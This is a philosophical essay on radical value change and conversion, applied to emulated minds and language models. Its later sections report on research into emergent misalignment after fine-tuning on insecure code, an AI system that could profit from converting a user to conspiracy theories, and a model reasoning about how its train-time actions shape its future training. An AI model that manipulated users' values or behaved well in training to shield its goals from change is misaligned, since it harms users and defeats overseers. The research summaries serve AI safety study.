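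Most of Paul's critics think the value of a transformative experience is easier to estimate than she allows. One reply is that we can ask people who have had it. In a thought experiment from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience, though nobody can describe it, so it seems rational to look. Someone whose present life is bad enough may also have good reason to change it without knowing what will follow.

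Paul answers that people who rely on others' reports aren't choosing on the basis of what the life would be like for them. She thinks a choice this personal should be authentic, meaning it should rest on values the chooser has assigned for herself.

Testimony about conversion has a more practical weakness. Most of the Unification Church recruits in Eileen Barker's study soon left, so a visitor who later questioned only the members would have heard from an unusually contented minority. Even a representative sample can mislead. Suppose half of all women who have given birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will decline one can't assume that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is one half. Similarly, someone thinking of joining a church doesn't know what kind of convert she would be.

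Other critics argue that people can learn something about a new experience from similar ones. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a fair guess about a yellow one, and a woman who helped to bring up a much younger brother knows something about being a parent. Paul replies that if the sister learned enough from her brother, she has already had the transformative experience, and parenthood won't be transformative for her. This reply is consistent, but it makes it hard to say in advance who faces the problem. The born-again Anglicans whom Stout and Dein interviewed had mostly grown up with vaguely Christian beliefs, so they may have had a good idea of what they were choosing.

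A third group of critics blames poor imagination. People can work out many things they have never considered. Perhaps people with better imaginations could work out what parenthood is like, starting from an evening's babysitting. This reply is least convincing when someone is about to gain a new sense, such as sight.

Villiger also cites a meta-analysis that found people no worse at predicting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones. That doesn't mean they predict either well, and predicting how happy one will be is different from predicting what one will care about.

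In *Transformative Decisions*, Reuter and Messerli (2018) asked how much it matters that people can't assign a value to an experience they haven't had. If imagined experience carries less than half of the weight in a decision, the other considerations can sometimes settle it without that value. Reuter and Messerli asked 53 childless adults to rate six considerations in deciding whether to have a child, each from 0 to 10. Imagining what parenthood would feel like received 17 percent of the total weight, slightly less than talking to a partner (20 percent) or the cost (19 percent).

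This is weaker evidence against Paul than it seems. Someone who rated all six considerations equally would give each 16.7 percent of the total. Someone who gave imagined experience the top mark of 10 would have to give the other five no more than 10 marks combined for it to reach half. The survey shows that people say they consider many things, but its method made it very unlikely to show that one of them dominates.

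### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery, which she calls revelation. Although the woman can't know whether she would enjoy life as a nun, she can know whether she wants to find out what it is like and who she would become. If she wants to find out, she can rationally enter the convent for that reason.

Few philosophers have accepted this. If the unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything she knows, as Paul maintains, it could presumably outweigh her curiosity too. Curiosity also can't help her choose between a convent and a revolutionary cell, since she would discover something in either. And it seems a poor reason to have a child, because the child has to live with the result.

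*Choosing to be changed* recommends making such choices on the basis of who one already is. In its example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what it will be like or how it will change her. But she values being a doctor and wants to help people in need, so she has a good reason to go, which she could explain to anyone her decision affects.

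This works because Julia's present values favour the step that may change them. They would rarely favour a conversion to something quite different. Saul's commitments, for example, gave him every reason to continue to Damascus and arrest Christians. But a mind that followed L. A. Paul's advice might convert very often. If it lived for a thousand years and valued discovery, it would have a reason to try a new faith whenever its current one became familiar, and so would choose to raise its own hazard rate.

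### Weighing present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he explains that he came to think of a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. For now, the present self makes decisions for the whole group. It should take account of future selves because they will live with the results, and it may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. It can give its own values a little extra weight, but Pettigrew doesn't set exact weights.

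*The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) explains how Pettigrew's approach fits into decision theory. Pettigrew treats uncertainty about future values like uncertainty about the weather, using statistics and other people's testimony to estimate how likely each set of values is. He then multiplies each self's values by the weight given to that self and adds the results.

Suppose a man values his present life at 10, and will still value it at 10 later if he stays as he is. Converting is worth 2 to him now and 20 to the convert he would become. If the later self has weight w and the present self has the rest,

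value of staying = 10(1 − w) + 10w = 10

value of converting = 2(1 − w) + 20w = 2 + 18w

Converting is better only if 2 + 18w is greater than 10, so w, the weight a man gives his converted self, must exceed 4/9. He should convert if he gives his two selves equal weight, but not if he gives his present self 60 percent of the weight.

A longer future strengthens the case for converting. Suppose every year of life counts equally, whether past or future. A man of forty who expects to live to eighty has half his years ahead of him, so w is 0.5 and he should convert. At sixty, w is only 0.25 and he should stay as he is. But a sixty-year-old mind that expects to live to a thousand has 94 percent of its years ahead of it, so it should convert. That verdict would reverse only if each past year counted about twenty times as much as each future year. Weighting selves by how long they last would therefore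 lead a young mind with a very long future to accept almost any conversion that its later self would love.

The figure of 4/9 also assumes that the convert's 20 and the present self's 10 are on the same scale. Randell describes the usual way of turning preferences into numbers, which economists call the von Neumann–Morgenstern method. It assigns 0 to a person's worst outcome, say staying at home, and 10 to her best, say a trip around the world. If she is indifferent between going to Italy for certain and an 80 percent chance of the world trip, with staying at home as the alternative, Italy is worth 8. But the 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, because a scale from 0 to 100 would represent the same choices.

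Each self's choices therefore fix its numbers only on its own scale. If one of the convert's points is worth half of one of the present self's, his 20 becomes 10, and converting can't win at any weight. If it is worth twice as much, his 20 becomes 40, and converting wins once w exceeds 4/19, or about 21 percent. Neither self's choices show which exchange rate is right.

Pettigrew proposes finding a difference that matters equally to both selves and using it as a common unit, a method he calls matching intervals. The difference between a mild and a severe toothache might serve, but a convert who believes that suffering brings him closer to God may mind toothache less than before. A common unit also doesn't determine how the zero points of the two scales line up. If the convert's zero equals 5 on the old scale, his 20 becomes 25, and the weight he needs falls to about 35 percent.

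Randell also objects that people sometimes value the risk itself. Mountaineers, for example, would not get the same thing from a climb without danger. If a convert also values the leap of faith, the gambles she would accept are a poor measure of how much she wants the life that follows.

Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, when the difficulty is that they are supposed to be that same person. Someone who gives up a promising career for a future self she can't identify with may feel she has sacrificed it for a stranger.

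### The Russian who distrusted his older self

Someone who expects to change for the worse can try to limit what their later self can do. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) discusses a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Knowing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that only his wife can consent to revoke. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he does lose them, and asks her to revoke the document. She refuses because she made her promise to the young man and thinks that only he could release her from it.

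Parfit approved of her refusal. He thought a person's survival consists in links of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. If the links become weak enough, it makes sense to speak of a new self, and the landowner has no more right to cancel the promise than a stranger would.

Beck thinks Parfit applied this idea selectively. If a promise can't bind a later self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's land. The wife has also lived through those years, so she may no longer be the self who made the promise. If her young husband has in effect died, she is his widow, and a document that requires his wife's consent no longer concerns her. The landowner also kept some of his memories, traits and projects when he lost his socialism, so he presumably keeps some right to release her from the promise.

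A difference in speed would weaken one of these objections. If an emulated Russian ran a thousand times faster than a human, three hundred years of his life would take less than four months of calendar time, so an overseer who had made him a promise would hardly have changed by the end of it.

The wife in Parfit's story would still have to decide whether to keep her promise. The story is persuasive partly because many readers admire the young man's ideals. If a young aristocrat instead feared that age would make him generous, and made his wife promise never to let him give anything to the peasants, few people would praise her for holding him to it. So a set of values does not have authority over later ones just because it came first.

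### Glad either way

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) starts with a harmless case. Harman was deciding whether to go to a film or work on her paper, realized that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. People often reason like this, and it usually seems sensible.

But suppose a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. If she does, she will love the child and be glad she had him, so by the same reasoning she should conceive now. If she waits, though, she will probably be glad she waited, so the reasoning also implies that she should wait. Parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant can be in a similar position, since they would love the person their child became either way.

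Harman sets aside cases in which the later gladness would be unreasonable, such as when a drug makes people delighted with terrible decisions. The girl's gladness would be a reasonable response to a child she loved. But she would love this particular child only because she had already had him, so her love is little evidence about whether to have him.

Another of Harman's examples is closer to conversion. Someone who likes being lazy and challenging authority considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. He knows that the army would make him tough and respectful, and that he would then value those traits. Harman doesn't think that future approval is a good argument for joining.

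She identifies a principle that could justify such reasoning. If people reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be worse placed then to know the facts or judge values, they should adopt that preference now. In a conversion, the convert and the restored copy disagree about whether the condition about judging values is met, because each thinks the other is the worse judge.

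A better way to use future gladness is to compare how a person would feel about the choice in each possible future. Someone who would be glad to have quit smoking, and sorry to have continued, has a good reason to quit. The comparison rarely favors conversion so clearly, because a man who would be glad to have joined a church usually wouldn't regret staying out of it.

### Where approval comes from

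Callard's argument that people can't create a value by approving of it helps explain why a convert's approval proves so little. Suppose someone has three values. She can't test one of them just by asking whether it is worth having, because she will use that same value in answering. She could ask whether a person with only the other two should adopt it, but she isn't that person. She could also check whether her values fit together. She might notice that caring so much about her looks conflicts with her commitment to equality and conclude that she should care less about them, but she could reach that conclusion without caring any less.

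A convert's approval of his new faith is circular in a similar way. He judges the faith partly by values it has taught him, so the more thorough his conversion, the more likely he is to approve.

This matters for public policy too. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend policies that steer people without forcing them, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. They hold that such policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew objects that this isn't enough if the policy changes what people value, because they will then be judging the result by values the policy helped to create.

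Approval is still weak evidence that a change in values was good, and its absence is stronger evidence that the change was bad. Suppose half of all changes in values are for the better, and people later approve of 90 percent of the good changes and 80 percent of the bad ones. Learning that someone approves raises the chance that the change was good only from 50 to 53 percent. Learning that they don't approve lowers it to 33 percent. An overseer should therefore give much more weight to a convert's regret than to a convert's approval.

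### Changes that are good for the person

A change might be justified because it makes someone's life go better, whatever they thought of it beforehand. *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (Hawkins, 2019) discusses a view on which the best choice for a person is the one that leads to the most future well-being. On this view, their present and past wishes don't affect what will be good for them later.

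Hawkins imagines Sharon, a gifted painter with recurring depression, who has come to believe she can't have her talent without her illness. A medicine would end the depression but also change her personality, and she would give up art. She would find other work that she loved just as much, have lasting relationships and be glad she took the medicine. Sharon doesn't want it, but Hawkins expects most readers to agree that it would be good for her.

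In another of Hawkins's examples, a scientist offers Chloe, whose life is going fairly well, a "magnificent alteration". It would erase her memories and values and give her the personality most likely to make her happy. Most people think Chloe should refuse, even if the woman who woke up would have a better life.

The obvious explanation is that the woman who woke up wouldn't be Chloe. One objection to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an unbeliever should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, rests on a similar thought. If faith would turn the unbeliever into a different person, he wouldn't be the one who received the reward.

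Hawkins finds this explanation unconvincing. She borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captor tells you that he will erase your mind, fill it with false memories and then torture you. It seems reasonable to fear the torture, which suggests that you would still be there to feel it. Saying instead that Chloe would survive but lose the values that made her who she was can't explain why the change is good for one and not for the other, because Sharon would lose many of her values as well.

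She herself suggests that radical change makes a person's life go badly during the transition. Someone who no longer enjoys her work or her friends has to find new ones, which takes years. Sharon has little to lose, because she is young and her illness is already damaging her relationships, while Chloe has a good deal to lose.

This makes the length of the life important. Suppose someone's present life is worth 5 points a year. If she changed radically, her next ten years would be worth nothing and each year after that would be worth 6 points. If she has forty years left, staying as she is gives her 200 points and changing gives her 180. If she has a thousand years left, the totals are 5,000 and 5,940. Changing is worthwhile if she has more than sixty years left. On Hawkins's account, as on a version of Pettigrew's that weights selves by how long they last, a radical change is easier to justify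 in a very long life.

But Hawkins asks only what is good for the person who changes, and deliberately leaves morality aside. A man might flourish in a movement that persecutes his neighbours. The average convert may not even gain much, since neither converts nor leavers in the Dutch panel became happier.

### When a change of values is learning

Some people approve of a change because they have come to see something they had missed. John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", dated his religious conversion to a storm at sea in 1748. He then captained slave ships for several years. In 1788 he published a pamphlet that condemned the slave trade and confessed his part in it. Almost everyone now thinks that Newton saw more clearly in old age than he had as a young captain. If so, it would be wrong to give his earlier values equal weight just because he approved of them at the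 time. The pamphlet also came forty years after the conversion, so moral improvement need not happen at the same time as a sudden change.

Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, gives a general reason to expect people to need new values. Nobody is born with a view on everything they will meet, so people have to form values about situations they had never considered. She distinguishes replacing a value, adding one and refining one. Someone refining a value might start out thinking that honesty means never knowingly saying anything false, then come to think that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

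Refinements are the easiest changes to defend as learning, because the earlier self would often accept the reasons for them. Replacements are harder to defend, but the earlier self might accept the reasons for some of them too. John Newton, for example, could have asked his younger self to think about what he had already seen below deck on slave ships.

An overseer could try something similar with an archived copy, showing it the arguments and evidence that moved the convert, but without the new friends, the sleepless nights or the fear of being left out. If the copy is persuaded, the arguments probably contributed to the conversion. If it isn't, the group may have swayed the convert, or the copy may be as blind to good reasons as Newton once was.

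People who think there are no truths about what is worth caring about will deny that anyone learns such a truth by changing values. They can still say that a change followed from values the person already held, as when someone who hates cruelty comes to oppose pig farming after finding out how farmers treat pigs. But when all of someone's values are replaced, people who hold this view have no standard outside the old and new values by which to call the change an improvement.

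### Judging how the change happened

People judge the result of a value change by different values before and after it, so Ammann suggests judging the process instead. She calls a change legitimate to the extent that the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert, but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love jazz. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. She ends up with the same new taste as Daniel, so the taste itself can't be what is wrong with her case. Ammann's third example is Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a video site keeps recommending it. Ammann considers this a mixed case because nobody forced Finley to watch, but a company's software chose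 the videos and may have encouraged a compulsive habit.

This approach has the advantage that an overseer can apply it without knowing which values are correct. It also has several problems.

Someone who changes their values in small steps can lose the wish to stop. Suppose a stranger offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one percent more like a murderer. He takes it, and is then slightly more willing to take another. He could refuse any of the pills, but he may keep choosing to take them until he becomes a murderer.

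*Consent may not justify unexpected changes.* An antidepressant can change what someone cares about without giving her any reasons for the change, and few people object if she chose to take it. But if a rare side effect changes her in a way she never expected, it is unclear whether her choice makes that change legitimate too.

*Some good changes can't be stopped halfway.* One reader of Ammann's argument compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop in the middle. Ammann accepts that her test would rule out some good changes. She wouldn't press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless people could back out. She thinks giving up that requirement would risk something much worse.

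*Ordinary social life might fail the test.* People who move to a new group often imitate its values until they come to hold them. Hardly anyone directs this process, and most people see nothing wrong with it.

Ammann's test is especially hard to apply to sudden conversions. In the cusp model, the student has months in which he could avoid his new friends, but very little time once his attitude begins to jump. So it makes more sense to ask whether he could have walked away while the pressure was building. Most visitors to the workshops Barker studied didn't join, which suggests that the workshops were more like Finley's video site than Elsa's cult.

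### Approval in advance and agreement between strangers

Another possibility is to ask people beforehand whether they approve of the process. A woman might agree to trust whatever she concludes after a year of reading both sides with her old friends around her, but not what she concludes after a month of isolation and little sleep. Her approval can't be a product of the new values, because she doesn't have them yet.

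But people can refuse changes that would be good for them, as Sharon does. In a very long life, it is also unclear whose approval should count. If each new self can revise the list of acceptable processes, the original person's approval counts for less with every conversion. But a list that nobody can revise would bind a mind more than 800 years old to rules its forty-year-old self wrote.

A further test is whether people who began with different values come to agree. If a Hindu, a Marxist and a banker all think hard about a question and reach the same answer, that answer probably doesn't just reflect their original values. Their agreement means much more if they reached it by different routes and without influencing one another, because Elsa's cult could also produce agreement by recruiting all three and making them love jazz.

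The table applies three of these tests to five people, assuming that Elsa is happy with her new taste and that someone gives Sharon the medicine against her wishes.

| Person | Approves afterwards | Approved the process beforehand | Directed it and could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, who learns to love jazz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A man who trains himself to admire violence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
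| Elsa, in the cult | Yes | No | No |
| Saul, on the road to Damascus | Yes | No | No |
| Sharon, after the medicine | Yes | No | No |

None of the three tests distinguishes Daniel from the man who admires violence, or Saul and Sharon from Elsa. To tell them apart, an overseer would have to judge by her own values whether jazz, violence, Christianity or a life without depression is worth having.

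People who rely on someone else's values don't always have to judge whether a change in those values was justified. A government that chose an emulated philosopher for her good sense can stop taking her advice if she undergoes a conversion that she can't explain to an earlier copy of herself. It only has to show that it no longer has its original reasons for trusting her, not that she is wrong.

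## Whether the human evidence applies to emulated people and trained imitations

An overseer who relies on an emulated philosopher would want to know how often to expect such a conversion, but the available rates all come from people with bodies, families and a life expectancy of about eighty years. An emulation would share these people's psychology but live in different circumstances, and a trained imitation might differ from them in both respects.

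### What an emulation would inherit

If the original person hated being alone and looked for meaning after a loss, a faithful emulation would too. This part of the human evidence applies to emulations almost by definition.

An emulation's first weeks might be the most dangerous, because they could meet several of Lofland and Stark's conditions for conversion at once. A new emulation remembers lying down to be scanned and wakes to learn that someone else has her house and husband. The staff who run her may be the only people she meets. If they share a strong ideology, she is in a similar position to a recruit who has just moved into a communal house. Her designers could reduce the risk by copying some of her friends along with her, if the friends agreed.

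The human evidence would apply less with each modification to a mind. One participant in the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* imagines a company that gives its minds a working memory of a million items instead of about seven, and lets them split and merge. Studies of students and churchgoers would reveal little about how such a mind changes its values.

### What would be different

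An emulation need not age. If conversion becomes rarer after thirty because the brain ages, an emulation would go through abrupt value changes more often than a human does. The effect could be large. At the rate estimated earlier for Americans under thirty, 97 percent of people would switch religion at least once in three hundred years, compared with 36 percent at the rate for older adults. Not having cancer or strokes should make an emulation's abrupt value changes slightly rarer.

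Having few outside ties should raise the rate. This is fairly secure but not certain, since Greil and Rudy did not find that conversion requires weak outside ties. Speed would weaken an emulation's ties even if nobody meant to isolate her. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute phone call to an ordinary person would take her about a week. At ten thousand times, it would take about ten weeks. Even the person who proposed the uploading plan accepts that an emulation running that much faster than everything around her might go insane. She would need companions running at her speed.

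Long reflection could raise or lower the rate of abrupt value change. Armstrong expected it to change people's values, but someone who has spent two hundred years considering objections to her values may have already heard most of the arguments that could move her. In the cusp model, a person whose commitment deepens holds out for longer and then changes by more. Nobody has observed a person reflecting for more than a few decades, so even the direction of the effect is a guess.

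Emulated people and trained imitations might have a social world unlike any human one. A company could staff a department with copies of one manager. The copies would bring one another few new ideas, so a first conversion should be rarer. But they would have the same weak points and would probably trust one another, so whatever converted one might well convert the rest. The average conversion rate could therefore fall even as the chance of the whole department converting together rose.

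An emulation's companions might also include AI systems whose goals favor changing her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob never wants to see them, but if he saw them, he would become a conspiracy theorist and always want more. Suppose the system's goal is to satisfy whatever preferences Bob has at each moment. Converting him loses 100 points at first, because he objects, and then earns 100 points every round. So the system should convert him whenever it expects to interact with him for more than two rounds, and the longer Bob lives, the smaller the initial loss is relative to the later gains.

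Designers could instead have the system always serve Bob's original preferences. But if Bob was a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules of this kind, and each either rewarded objectionable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. Lasting companions could keep an emulation's values steady, as suggested earlier, but a companion built to please her could cause abrupt changes in them.

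### Would an emulation stay loyal to its original?

The weaker claim in the uploading proposal is that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and would protect her if it became powerful. The stronger claim is that some emulations could serve their originals almost perfectly. The proposer is confident of the weaker claim, but suspects that near-perfect loyalty would usually decay over time into the weaker kind, or worse, unless the emulation kept studying its original.

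A conversion might leave the weaker kind of loyalty intact. Converts usually still love their brothers and sisters. But an emulation who now believes that unbelievers are damned may decide that the kindest thing she can do for her original is to save the original's soul by force, so caring a little doesn't protect the original much. The original can also change. If she enters a convent, she and her emulation will want different things even if the emulation hasn't changed.

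One participant in the discussion thought their own values had changed within ten years, and expected a faster-running copy of themselves to diverge quickly. The proposer answered that people usually endorse such changes. The participant guessed that 70 percent of this endorsement is close to a tautology, because people value what they now value. They guessed that another 20 percent is self-justification, and that only 10 percent reflects changes the earlier self would have approved of. They could easily imagine being horrified by the person they would become after hundreds of years of drift.

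The proposer replied that their past self does endorse their present one. The participant objected that a four-year-old would want the money spent on sweets and toys. The proposer answered that they had wanted to play with swords at that age and still did, and that minds become much more stable in adulthood. The participant agreed that minds become more stable but thought preferences still change over decades.

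The percentages are guesses, and neither the proposer nor the participant could consult a past self. Lersch found that adults change very little on average in ten years, which supports the proposer's view for a single decade. The finding offers little reassurance about hundreds of years, which was the participant's worry.

### Imitations learn from stories

A trained imitation learns from what people write, and people write about dramatic changes more often than uneventful lives. Suppose that 100 people in 10,000 undergo a sudden conversion and half of them write about it, while only 1% of the others write about their faith. That produces 50 accounts of sudden conversion and 99 other accounts. About a third of the accounts used to train the model would then describe a sudden conversion, although only 1% of the people had one.

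The table compares the three kinds of mind.

| | Human | Emulation | Trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of any tendency to convert | Genes, upbringing, experience | The original's brain | Examples in the training data |
| Ageing | Unavoidable | Only if designers simulate it | None, though it may imitate age |
| Need for company | Real | Real, if the copy is accurate | Possibly only imitated |
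| What a lasting change alters | The brain | The simulated brain | The model's weights, or notes it keeps |
| Way back to the old values | None that is reliable | Restart an archived copy | Reload old weights or delete the notes |

A language model can portray a conversion without undergoing one, because writing the portrayal does not change its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If a user asks for Saul's memoirs, the model can describe the light on the road to Damascus and write as a believer for twenty pages. If the next user asks for a soup recipe, the recipe will show no sign of the conversion. To show that the model's own dispositions had changed, researchers would have to find the change in unrelated tasks, and in what the model does as well as what it writes.

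A model that imitates a person perfectly may still be unlike that person. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a model that predicts a human to an alien actress, who has to be cleverer than her character to predict what the character will do. She can play a convert without changing her own beliefs, and her own aims could change without the audience noticing. The uploading proposal would reduce this danger by also training the model on recordings of the person's brain activity, which makes prediction easier and leaves less need for a cleverer system inside the model.

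Another participant in that discussion is helping to develop "sideloading", which approximates a person by giving a language model a very long description of them. The person's values are then part of the model's input, and later text can weaken their effect.

### What a long conversation does to a language model

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested how much later text changes a model's positions. They asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to do, and then asked again. They also set tasks in which the model's choice of action implied a position. For example, a model might say it supports veganism and then choose a steakhouse.

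In one experiment, pairs of models argued for ten rounds about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In another, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, such as *The Conservative Mind*, and answered 51 survey questions on subjects like gun control. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed.

| Model | Debate: words | Debate: actions | Reading: words | Reading: actions |
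|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok-4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |

When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent of its stated positions but only 43.3 percent of its actions. In debate, Claude-4-Sonnet's actions changed more than its stated positions. An overseer who only asked a model about its views would therefore miss some changes in its actions and overestimate others.

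The models also changed in a different order from the Dutch converts, whose behaviour changed first. In the persuasion experiments, the models' stated positions shifted within the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. If this difference is real, an overseer can't assume that an imitation would show the warning signs of human conversion in the same order.

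These shifts are not abrupt changes in values. The researchers chose safety requests on which two models disagreed, so the debate figures are probably higher than they would be for typical questions. Some answers might also change if researchers simply asked the same question twice. Companies also train these models to be helpful assistants, which may make the models more willing than most people to go along with whoever is talking to them.

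The models may also have picked up the general slant of the texts rather than responded to particular facts in them. If particular facts had caused the change, hiding them should have undone most of it. Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each survey topic, and this had no consistent effect. In a smaller test with conservative texts, Grok-4 changed its position 90 percent of the time, and still did so with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden, but DeepSeek-V3.1's shift fell from about 17 to 7 percent.

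Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately afterwards, so their results don't show how long the shifts would last. The models' weights had not changed, so a new conversation without the earlier text would start from the old positions. But some assistants now carry memories from one conversation to the next, and an imitation that lived for centuries would have to do something similar. In such a system, a shift caused by the accumulated text could last as long as the system kept that text.

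In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) studied longer histories, but measured how well models follow a user's changing beliefs rather than whether the models themselves change. An AI system watching over an emulation would need this skill to tell a change based on new evidence from one caused by pressure. They built 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 conversations each and tested seven models, mostly from 2024. With access to earlier conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.83 out of 1 for following changes based on evidence, but 0.61 for resisting drift when there was no new evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81, respectively.

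The drift score is hard to interpret because its published formula multiplies the change the model reports by the change in the user's actual belief. If the user's belief did not change at all, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score, whatever it reported.

Both studies cover very short periods compared with a long life. A person could read 80,000 words in about six hours, and the average *BeliefShift* history is shorter.

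### When training changes more than developers intended

Training can change a model more lastingly than conversation, because it alters the weights. In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. A team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

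This resembles conversion more than the shifts in conversation do, because a narrow influence changes behaviour across many areas. One proposed explanation, close to James's, is that the model has learned from human writing how malicious characters behave, and fine-tuning moves such a character from the edge to the centre. Other researchers think the model picks up the intention that the examples imply, or that something in the training process favours broad changes over narrow ones. Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody has yet been able to test these explanations against one another, because each rests on different models and data.

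Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, discuss another possibility, that fine-tuning makes the model partly forget its safety training and return towards its earlier state. That state would be an unwelcome set point. They found weak support for this. On the larger question sets, the questions a model answered worst after fine-tuning tended to be ones it had also answered badly before its safety training, but the average correlation was only about 0.3.

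Researchers disagree about whether the change is abrupt. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the internal change behind misalignment happens within a narrow window of training, a result that *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) treats as established. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve openly available models, both very large. Affected models had learned, on average, 93 percent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared.

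In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as a comparison model trained on secure code until step 8 of 40, then got sharply worse. Schreiber and Goldstein asked both models to finish a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The comparison model said it would end the friendship, while the other described threatening the person with a gun and making them beg for their life. But the researchers saved each model only about eight times during training, so they could not see how quickly it changed between saves, just as a yearly questionnaire cannot show how quickly a person changed during the year.

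Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose smoothly as a model's error on its training examples fell. Misalignment could still rise suddenly over time, because most of the fall in error can happen within a few training steps.

The most sceptical paper is *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Misaligned answers rose sharply as soon as the risky advice began. Forty examples of safe advice then seemed to realign the model, and more risky advice seemed unable to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. A sudden shift inside the model, like the one Turner and colleagues had reported, appeared in the first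 round of training but not in later ones, so it was not a reliable sign of misbehaviour.

The scoring can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, counted an answer as misaligned only if another model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100. If a model's scores fell steadily from 80 to 31, the count would stay at zero, then jump as they fell below 30. The count also doesn't show what kind of change took place. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen sets of examples. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

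This research suggests that a long-lived imitation faces a danger not found in human records. An imitation of a security expert might come to want to wipe out humanity if it learned through fine-tuning to write deliberately flawed code for training exercises. People who do that job don't usually change in this way. A mind that worked for centuries would have to learn many jobs, but the risk depends on what its developers train it on and how often, rather than on how long it has lived. A model whose weights never change can't convert in this way.

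### Models that think about their own training

A mind might also try to protect its values from training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found early signs of this in transcripts they read at Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models, though the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. In some transcripts, it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers' best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and may start to reason about what earns them.

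If such reasoning works, it should lower the rate of jumps that come from training. In these transcripts, GLM-5.3 was protecting goals that it took to be the ones its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that training wouldn't change its goals. The reasoning would protect whatever values a mind held at the time, including any it had acquired in a jump the day before. The transcripts came from evaluations rather than training, so they can't show whether this reasoning has ever affected what a model learned.
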